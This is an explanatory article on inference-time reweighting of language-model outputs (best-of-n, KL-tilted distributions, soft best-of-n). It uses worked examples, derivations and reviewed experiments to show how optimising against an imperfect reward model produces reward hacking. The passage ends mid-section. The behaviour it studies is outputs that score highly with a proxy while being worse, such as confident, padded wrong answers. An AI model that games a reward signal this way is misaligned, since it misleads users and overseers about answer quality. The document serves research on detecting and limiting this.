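# Inference-time reweighting of language model outputs to reduce reward hacking

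## What does it mean to reweight a model's outputs, and what is reward hacking?

Inference-time reweighting is a family of methods for getting better answers from a language model at inference time, when the model is being used rather than trained, without changing its parameters. In the most common form, the model writes several candidate answers to a prompt, a second program scores them, and the method makes high-scoring candidates more likely to reach the user than they would be with the language model alone.

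The main alternative to reweighting is reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to produce high-scoring outputs. This training takes a lot of computation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), fine-tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter language model this way took about 320 GPU-days. Reweighting needs only the scorer and some extra computation per request, and an operator can adjust its strength at any time.

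Both approaches rely on a score that only approximates the quality of an answer. If either one pushes hard enough towards high scores, it can produce answers that score very well but are worse than what the model would have written unaided. This is called reward hacking.

### The base model and the reward model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for each prompt x the model defines a probability distribution over complete answers y, written p(y|x). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) works with this distribution throughout and ignores the token-by-token process, which is a convenient simplification for most of what follows.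 The model whose outputs a method reweights is the base model, which papers also call the reference model or reference policy. It has often been fine-tuned already; "base" only means that it is the starting point.

The scorer is usually a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x,y). Stiennon and colleagues built theirs out of people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and released a dataset of about 65,000 such comparisons. They took a language model that could already summarise, added an output layer that returns one number, and trained the network to give the higher number to the summary that the human had chosen. For a chosen summary y₁ and a rejected one y₀, the loss to minimise is

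−log σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance a person prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores differ by 1, the model predicts that the higher-scoring item is preferred 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of human-written summaries to 0 by convention.

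A reward model's score is a prediction of human judgement, and it can be wrong in identifiable ways. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the larger of their two reward models preferred it only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 76% for human judges. The model had learned a bias towards longer summaries. They also tested a post's title as a summary against the same title repeated twice. The larger model wrongly scored the repeated title higher in about 40% of cases, and the smaller model did so in 15%.

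Some of a reward model's errors come from noise in the preference labels it is trained on. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, simulated this kind of noise by treating one reward model's scores as the truth and drawing each preference at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, which reversed a third of their 300,000 labels. Doubling the number of comparisons in the summarisation project raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. The errors are therefore unlikely to vanish at any affordable scale, and Korbak and colleagues say that a reward model is always a proxy.

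The proxy reward is the computable score that a method uses to choose between answers. The true reward is the quality that somebody actually wants, such as correctness. Many papers call the true reward the "gold reward", following Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The true reward normally can't be computed in deployment, because anyone who could compute it would use it to choose the answers instead of a proxy.

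Experimenters get around this in two ways. Some choose tasks with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions or school mathematics. Others treat a large reward model as the truth and train smaller ones to imitate it. Aouad and colleagues, for example, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. This design is cheap and repeatable, but the large model has faults of its own, so the experiment measures disagreement between two models and only indirectly measures disagreement with people.

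Reward hacking is a rise in proxy reward that comes with a fall in true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) defines it precisely for reweighting methods with a single parameter, where raising the parameter increases the expected proxy reward and moves the outputs further from the base model. Hacking occurs if the parameter has a value above which the expected true reward is lower than at that value. True reward often rises before it falls, and raising the parameter past the peak is over-optimisation.

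### A four-answer example

Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt has only four possible answers. All the numbers here are invented.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | 0 |

For A, B and C, the proxy gives better answers higher scores. D is the reward hack, which could be a long, confident, well-formatted answer that is wrong. Its true reward is zero, but the reward model scores it two points above C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that people would choose D over C.

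Without reweighting, the base model produces D only 1% of the time. Its expected true reward is 0.50 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0, or about 0.50, and its expected proxy reward is 0.72. A procedure that always returned the answer with the highest proxy reward would return D. Its proxy reward would be 4, but its true reward would be 0, lower than the base model's 0.50. The best answer is C, which has only the second-highest proxy reward.

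### Best-of-n

The simplest reweighting method, best-of-n, draws n answers independently from the base model, scores each with the proxy reward, and returns the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to compare scoring rules, with n as high as 2,048. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues made it their main method in *WebGPT* (2021). Their system was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that searched the web and wrote long answers to questions from Reddit, and they drew 4, 16 or 64 attempts per question. At the largest model size, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to the same model's answers without selection 68% of the time. When reinforcement learning against the same reward model was used instead of selection, the figure was 58%.

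Those are old results on an old model, and Nakano and colleagues point out that sixty-four attempts let the system visit many more websites and judge them with hindsight, which complicates the comparison. Still, the results show why the method caught on. It needs no training beyond the reward model, though it uses extra computation on every question.

Best-of-n is also easy to analyse, so researchers have often used it to study Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of each output. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then all n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all score strictly lower with probability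 F⁻(y)^n. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns y exactly when the first event happens and the second does not, so it returns y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

In the example with n = 10, the probability of returning D rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The probability of returning C is 0.99^10 − 0.80^10, or 79.7%. These probabilities depend only on the order of the scores, so they would be the same whether D had a proxy reward of 4 or 400. Stiennon and colleagues list this property among the method's advantages.

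### The tilted distribution

Best-of-n is a rule of thumb, and a reweighting method needs a stated objective to define what it should aim for. Expected reward alone is the obvious objective but a poor one, because maximizing it puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, or splits it among the top scorers if there is a tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be a defect even with a perfect reward, since a model that can produce only one text has lost the variety that made it useful. With an imperfect reward, the single answer may also be D.

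The remedy is to charge a price for moving away from the base model. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a reweighted distribution q it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y|x) log( q(y|x) / p(y|x) ),

where the sum runs over all answers y. In words, it is the average, over answers drawn from q, of the log of the factor by which reweighting has multiplied their probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. A case mentioned in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a feel for the scale: if one keeps drawing from the base model until an answer falls in some chosen set, the divergence is minus the log of that set's probability. Keeping half the probability mass costs 0.69 nats, and keeping a hundredth costs 4.61.

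When the reward is learned, one reason to stay close to the base model is that the reward model was trained on comparisons between texts of roughly the kind the base model writes. Stiennon and colleagues included a KL penalty in their training partly to stop the outputs from drifting to texts unlike any in the reward model's training data.

So the objective is expected proxy reward minus a penalty:

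J(q) = E_q(r) − (1/β) KL(q‖p).

The number β sets the exchange rate, and a large β makes distance cheap. A few lines of algebra find the best q. Multiplying by β leaves the location of the maximum unchanged and gives

β J(q) = Σ q(y|x) ( β r(x,y) − log( q(y|x) / p(y|x) ) ).

Since β r is the log of exp(β r), the two terms in the bracket merge into one logarithm:

β J(q) = −Σ q(y|x) log( q(y|x) / ( p(y|x) exp(β r(x,y)) ) ).

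The quantity p(y|x) exp(β r(x,y)) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum over all answers C, and define

π_β(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(β r(x,y)) / C.

Substituting this in gives

β J(q) = log C − KL(q‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals π_β, so π_β is the unique maximiser. Korbak and colleagues brought this result to the attention of people who train language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same short proof for sequences of an agent's states. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino note in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) that the distribution has precedents in the information theory of the 1960s and 1970s.

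Changing p into π_β is called tilting, and β sets its strength. At β = 0, π_β is the same as the base model. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer that the base model can produce. Korbak et al. and Beirami et al. instead use β for the weight of the penalty on distance from the base model, so a large β in their formulas means weak tilting.

Tilting multiplies the base model's odds of one answer over another by exp(β × the difference in reward), because the constant C cancels when the two are compared. With a Bradley–Terry reward model and β = 1, that factor equals the predicted odds that a person prefers the first answer to the second. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and π_β as the posterior.

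In the four-answer example at β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.50, 0.82, 1.40 and 0.55, which sum to C = 3.27. Dividing each weight by C gives the probabilities below, shown next to those of best-of-10.

| | Base model | Tilted, β = 1 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.153 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.106 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.430 | 0.797 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.096 |
| KL from base model, nats | 0 | 0.60 | 1.24 |

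The objective J is 0.72 for the base model and 1.18 for the tilted distribution. It is −0.61 for always answering D, because making a one-in-a-hundred answer certain incurs a KL penalty of 4.61 nats, which exceeds the reward of 4. The rows for D and KL show that the tilted distribution gives the hack a larger share of the probability than best-of-10 does, even though it has moved less than half as far from the base model. This happens because tilting responds to the size of D's inflated score, while best-of-n responds only to its rank.

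The proof shows that tilting achieves the most proxy reward for a given distance from the base model. True reward doesn't appear in the derivation, so if the proxy is bad, even an exact tilt may not increase true reward.

### Why nobody samples from it exactly

Nobody can evaluate π_β for a real language model, because the formula includes C, a sum over every text that the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, and each term of the sum would need a separate call to the reward model. Working one token at a time doesn't avoid this problem. Khalaf and colleagues write out the probability of the next token under the tilted distribution, and its denominator contains a sum over every possible continuation of the text so far.

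The sum C is easy to compute when there are few possible answers. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues restrict a model to the letters A to E on multiple-choice science questions, so C has at most five terms. This setup is useful for research, but few people use language models that way.

In principle, we can sample from π_β without computing the sum. If the proxy reward has a known upper bound, we can draw answers from the base model and keep each with probability exp(β × (its reward − the upper bound)). The first answer kept is an exact sample from π_β. This takes about 17 draws on average in the example at β = 1, but it can take an enormous number for a real model. The output layer of an ordinary reward model also has no upper bound.

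Practical methods therefore approximate the tilt by drawing a manageable number of answers from the base model and choosing among them. Best-of-n takes the answer with the highest proxy reward, while soft best-of-n picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(β × proxy reward). How well best-of-n approximates the tilt depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the two converge under simplifying assumptions, and a later analysis showing that they need not do so for finite n.

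### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Best-of-n has no β, so researchers compare it with other methods by its KL divergence, for which they use a famous formula:

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Suppose no two answers tie in score and no single answer has noticeable probability. Each answer can then be replaced by its quantile u, the share of the base model's probability that lies on answers scoring no higher. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n draws has density n u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of log(n u^(n−1)) under that density. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

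The formula gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats for n = 100. In the chosen-set picture, best-of-10 moves as far from the base model as keeping only the top quarter of its probability, and best-of-100 moves as far as keeping only the top 2.7%. The growth is logarithmic, so ten times the computation adds about 2.2 nats.

Stiennon and colleagues presented the formula in a footnote as the exact value, and several later papers did the same. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Even if best-of-n returns the better output every time, its KL divergence from the original model is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is too high because it doesn't account for repeated draws, which make no difference once the sample contains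 the better output.

The same work bounds the error. If no answer has probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 100 and δ at one in a million, that is a negligible 0.02 nats. So the formula is close to exact for paragraph-length answers, where almost every draw is a new text. It is exact only when scores are continuously distributed, as the derivation assumes, or when n = 1, where both the formula and the true divergence are zero. For short answers the error can be large. In the four-answer example, the true divergence is 1.24 nats for best-of-10 and 2.87 for best-of-100, while the formula gives 1.40 and 3.62. Many experiments on reward hacking use short question-answering tasks, so the error is worth checking before drawing conclusions from a plot with KL divergence on an axis. Beirami and colleagues propose an alternative that uses the base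 model's probability of the returned answer to estimate the divergence. They conjecture that on average it never understates the true value, based on tens of thousands of random numerical trials, but they give no proof.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound from KL to the wider family of f-divergences, which includes the chi-squared divergence. The older KL formula is still the usual measure. Aouad and colleagues plot their 2026 experiments against it, with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to 8.0 nats.

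KL divergence measures how much a model has been optimised, and should not be read as a measure of harm. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal average proxy reward. Human judges rated the two about equally, although the reinforcement-learned model had a larger KL divergence from its starting point. The formula they used for best-of-n can overstate its divergence, so the real difference was, if anything, larger than they thought.

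## Why does true quality first rise and then fall as reweighting gets stronger?

In the four-answer example, reweighting helps at first, because most of the probability that A and B lose goes to C, the best answer. But D outranks C, so stronger reweighting eventually takes probability away from C as well.

| | Chance of A or B | Chance of C | Chance of D | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
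| Base model (β = 0 or n = 1) | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Tilted, β = 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

Under tilting, the true reward peaks at about 0.59, near β = 0.8. For best-of-n it has a short formula:

0.9 × 0.99^n − 0.3 × 0.8^n − 0.3 × 0.5^n.

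The two subtracted terms are the quality lost to samples that contain nothing better than B or A. They shrink fast and are almost zero by n = 10. The factor 0.99^n, which is the probability that D has not yet been drawn, shrinks slowly and keeps falling after the other terms are negligible. True quality therefore peaks at n = 10, and from n = 59 onwards best-of-n does worse than a single draw.

Best-of-n and tilting both choose between answers using only proxy reward, so their effect on true reward depends on one curve, the average true reward of the answers at each level of proxy reward. In the example, this curve rises from A to C and falls at D. Most research on over-optimisation is about the shape of this curve, especially at high proxy reward, where there is little data.

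### Ranks and score sizes

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton could rescale all their proxy rewards after the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without redoing the best-of-n results. Tilting depends on the gaps between scores, which hurts in the four-answer example but can also help.

Suppose D scores 2.1 instead of 4, just ahead of C. Best-of-100 still returns D 63% of the time and still has a true reward of 0.33. Tilting at β = 2 now gives D only 5% of the probability, and the true reward is 0.79 instead of 0.25. But if D scores 400, tilting at only β = 0.02 gives D 97% of the probability.

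Tilting is safer than best-of-n when the reward model slightly misorders good answers, but riskier when the reward model gives a few bad answers enormous scores. Best-of-n with enough draws and tilting with a large enough β both return the hack, D, almost every time.

### The winner's curse

In an auction where every bidder estimates the value of the same item, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Khalaf and colleagues apply the term to best-of-n, where the answers correspond to the bidders and their proxy rewards to the estimates. The more answers are sampled, the more likely it is that the selected one scored highest because of an error by the reward model.

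This is often given as the whole explanation of reward hacking, but it is not enough to make the true reward fall. Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, that both are normally distributed, and that both average zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that answers with proxy reward r then have an average true reward of

r × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

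If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, the expected true reward is half the proxy reward. With both standard deviations set to 1, the expected proxy rewards for best-of-10, best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 are 2.18, 3.55 and 4.58, while the expected true rewards are 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29. The gap between them, known as the winner's curse, keeps widening, but the true reward still rises.

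Other kinds of independent noise can make the true reward fall from its peak, but not below the base model's level. If the errors are independent of quality, a better answer is always at least as likely to score highly as a worse one, so favouring high scores never favours worse answers on average. When best-of-100 has a true reward of 0.33 against the base model's 0.50, the proxy's errors must therefore depend on the kind of answer.

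Gao, Schulman and Hilton illustrate this with answer length. Longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the model learns to score longer answers higher. Selection then picks answers that are longer than any in that data and past the point where extra length helps. In their 2018 taxonomy of Goodhart effects, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this "extremal" Goodhart and call selection on noise "regressional" Goodhart.

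Some imperfect proxies cannot be hacked. Aouad and colleagues consider a proxy that equals an answer's average true reward, given everything that can be inferred about that answer from the preference data. In their model, any method that uses such a proxy has an expected true reward equal to its expected proxy reward, so the two rise together. The proxy can be very inaccurate about individual answers as long as it is right on average among those it scores highly. Training a reward model on ordinary comparisons does not guarantee this.

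### The 2022 measurements and later replications

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of the rise and fall. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Most of the answers came from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3-family model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

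They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and found that best-of-n follows

gold reward = d (a − b d),

where the base model's reward is set to zero and a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. (The paper calls them α and β.) The curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at zero at d = a/b. Since d is a square root, the KL divergence at which all the gains are gone is four times the divergence at the peak. If a proxy peaked at 2 nats, or 19 draws, best-of-n would need 8 nats, or about 8,100 draws, to fall back to the level of the base model.

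The formula started as a guess based on runs of up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. It then held in tests with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence than a good fit to the original data, although it comes from a single family of models and one set of prompts.

Larger proxies did better. As the number of parameters grew, both constants changed smoothly, and b, which controls the decline, shrank. The paper attributes most of b to extremal errors, and attributes a being lower than the proxy's own slope to selection on noise. This interpretation is plausible, but the paper does not test it separately.

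More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced its decline, though the effect did not follow a formula as simple as the one for reward model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data did not improve the gold reward over one pass, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

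Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter base model as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. These were the only two sizes tested.

Besides having its own faults, the gold model is the same type of neural network as the proxies and may share their mistakes, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are.

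Khalaf and colleagues repeated the design in 2025 with small open models. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and they trained proxies of about 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They report true quality rising and then falling in several of these runs. They add that when a proxy conflicts with the true reward from the start, the base model without reweighting does best.

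A more artificial test used a proxy that was perfect except among its highest-scoring answers, where its relationship to the true reward was reversed. The true reward still rose and then fell as n grew. A proxy can therefore be accurate on nearly everything the base model writes and still fail under selection, because a large n favors the highest-scoring answers, where the proxy is wrong.

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues varied the amount of data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and tilting gave the same pattern.

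The exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. For the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, too close to separate them. The square root fitted better in tests on the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M fitted badly, explaining 57%.

They also derive the pattern from a simple model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The gain in true reward over the base model is then at most

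σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum accounts for the early growth with the square root of KL that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw. The second is a ceiling set by the data. Once K passes it, moving further from the base model cannot raise the bound, so the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The bound predicts a plateau. It does not by itself explain a fall, which requires the proxy to be misleading as well as uninformed.

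*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their judgements, also links larger reward models to higher gold scores. It tested only a sparse grid of 16 configurations, however, and used the same learned evaluator to assign the gold scores and to choose which training checkpoints to count.

### Is hacking inevitable?

The experiments show a single peak, but they cover a handful of models. Khalaf and colleagues looked for a mathematical reason. As in the derivation of the KL formula for best-of-n, they assume that no two answers tie and replace each proxy reward with its quantile u. A reweighting method with strength θ then has a density p_θ(u) over quantiles. They require two properties of it:

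- Monotone likelihood ratio: for any θ₂ > θ₁, the ratio p_θ₂(u) / p_θ₁(u) increases with u. Raising the strength always favours higher-scoring answers relative to lower-scoring ones.
- The derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ is continuous in u and increases with u.

Best-of-n has both properties. Its density is n u^(n−1), so the ratio of the densities at n₂ and n₁, where n₂ > n₁, is (n₂/n₁) u^(n₂−n₁), and the derivative of the log density with respect to n is 1/n + log u. Both expressions increase with u.

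The theorem states that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as θ grows or has exactly one turning point. This leaves four regimes:

| Regime | True reward as strength grows |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| "Reward grokking" | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout |

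In the hacking regime, the reweighting strength at which true quality peaks is the hacking threshold. HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing the strength, searches for this threshold and relies on there being only one.

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem does not show that true quality must rise and then fall, although their abstract published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS calls this pattern "an inevitable property of a broad class of inference-time mechanisms". Three of the theorem's four regimes contain no rise followed by a fall, and its assumptions do not rule them out. True quality keeps improving as reweighting gets stronger if the proxy is good enough, and declines from the start if the proxy is bad enough.

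The theorem is also too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking and between its 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 for all others. This could happen if the reward model gives low scores to short correct answers, middling scores to padded wrong ones, and the top 1% of scores to hacks. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then 0.5^n + 0.99^n − 0.9^n. It is 0.59 at n = 1, 0.37 at n = 3, 0.71 at n = 25 and 0.13 at n = 200, so it has two turning points.

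The gap in the proof is that it applies a classical result about sign changes, which holds for a fixed function, to a function that changes with θ. For best-of-n, one extra assumption repairs it: the true reward must itself turn at most once as u goes from 0 to 1. If r*(u) is the true reward at quantile u, and it is smooth, integration by parts gives the derivative of the expected true reward with respect to n as

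∫ r*′(u) (−log u) u^n du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Because −log u is positive, r*′(u)(−log u) changes sign only where r*′(u) does, which is at most once under the extra assumption. The product also no longer depends on n, so the classical result applies and the expected true reward has at most one turning point. The four-answer example meets the extra assumption, since its true reward rises through A, B and C and then drops. Whether a real reward model meets it has to be tested empirically. If it doesn't, an operator who has measured the true reward at only a few strengths could mistake a local peak for the best one.

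### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty in the tilting objective can fail completely if the proxy's errors have heavy tails. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of one exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

To see why the penalty fails, suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. Raising the combined probability of those answers to one in a thousand increases the average proxy reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. Giving a millionth of the probability to answers that score above a million also adds about 1.5, but with a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats. Shifting probability to even higher-scoring answers can raise the average proxy reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close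 to zero. Nearly all the outputs stay the same, so if the extreme scores are errors, the true reward is no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

With an exponential tail, where the proxy reward exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the same change requires about 1 nat of KL divergence per point of reward at either threshold, so a limit on KL divergence also limits the proxy reward.

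The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not that reinforcement learning would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training that weighs reward against a KL penalty would more often drive both up together. The problem is more direct for tilting, because if the reward is heavy-tailed, the normalising sum C is infinite for every β above zero and there is no tilted distribution to approximate. C is finite for real models because they have finitely many possible outputs of a given length, but a few outliers can dominate it even at a tiny β, as D did when it scored 400.

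Best-of-n avoids this extreme sensitivity to score sizes, but heavy tails can still undo its gains. Kwa and colleagues analyse a similar method, which keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, the expected true reward returns to its average under the base model as the threshold rises. This happens because almost every answer with a very high score got that score through a huge error, which is unrelated to the answer's quality.

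A KL penalty is enough when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. In the case of tilting, suppose the proxy reward is V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The tilting factor then splits into exp(βV) × exp(βX). Because V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. Tilting with the proxy therefore gives the same true reward as tilting with V directly at the same β, and the errors only add to the KL divergence.

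The error's independence from true reward matters as much as its tails do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals the true reward for answers more than 1 away from the mean, and adds normal noise with standard deviation 2 for the rest. This proxy has light tails and is unbiased at every level of quality. But extreme scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors, so even the strictest threshold cannot raise the expected true reward above 1.

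Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The reward distributions looked roughly normal, except for Starling on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous. Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Using the best of these in 1% of outputs would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

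These reward models appear to be light-tailed, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts and both models are old. However, light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent, because the features that inflate a reward model's score also make answers worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models.

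### When wrong answers have the longer tail

On problems with checkable answers, researchers can study this dependence directly by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) starts from the observation that best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer in the sample outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

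Drawing a second answer (going from n = 1 to n = 2) raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer has a better than even chance of outscoring a random incorrect one. Accuracy at large n depends on whether correct or incorrect answers have the most extreme scores. Combining these two conditions gives the same four regimes as before, and hacking occurs when correct answers usually outscore incorrect ones but incorrect answers have the longer upper tail.

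If both groups have normally distributed scores, hacking requires correct answers to have the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger standard deviation. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting this equal for correct answers (c) and wrong ones (w) gives the point at which the wrong answers catch up:

n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

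This gives a rough estimate of where the decline starts, and it is extremely sensitive to the spread of the scores. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, they catch up at about 7 draws. At 1.3 it takes about 260 draws, and at 1.2 about 270,000. Two reward models with nearly identical average accuracy can therefore behave very differently under best-of-n, and one may show no decline at any practical n.

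In this analysis, best-of-n keeps improving however heavy the overall tail is, as long as correct answers supply most of the extreme scores. Even then, it improves much more slowly with an imperfect reward model than with a perfect checker. With a perfect checker, best-of-n fails only if no draw is correct, and the chance of that falls exponentially with n. With an imperfect reward model whose scores are normally distributed, the chance of failure falls only about as fast as a power of n.

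Yano and colleagues tested six open reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, chosen from the top of a current leaderboard. They used an existing collection of answers to problems in mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The models that wrote the answers are older and mostly small, such as Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The true reward is whether an answer is correct, so the results don't depend on the accuracy of a second reward model.

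Correct answers had higher average scores than wrong answers across the reported settings. The scores of wrong answers often varied more, though one of the six reward models was largely an exception, and this combination of a lower average and higher variance leads to reward hacking. As n grew, best-of-n accuracy kept improving in some settings, levelled off in others, and fell in others. Declines were particularly common with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

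## How can the strength of reweighting be set so that it stops in time?

True quality can peak after a handful of draws or after hundreds of thousands, so no single strength is safe for every reward model. An operator needs to know where the peak is and have a control fine enough to stop there. Best-of-n is coarse because it has no setting between one draw and two, a step that can move the outputs by 0.19 nats. Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson allow finer adjustment, and HedgeTune is an algorithm for finding the right setting.

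### Soft best-of-n

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, define the method in three steps:

1. Draw n answers independently from the base model.
2. Score each one with the proxy reward, and give answer i the probability exp(β r_i) / Σ_j exp(β r_j), where the sum runs over the n answers drawn.
3. Return one of the n answers, picked at random with those probabilities.

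Their formulas use a temperature λ equal to 1/β, while Khalaf and colleagues write λ for β itself.

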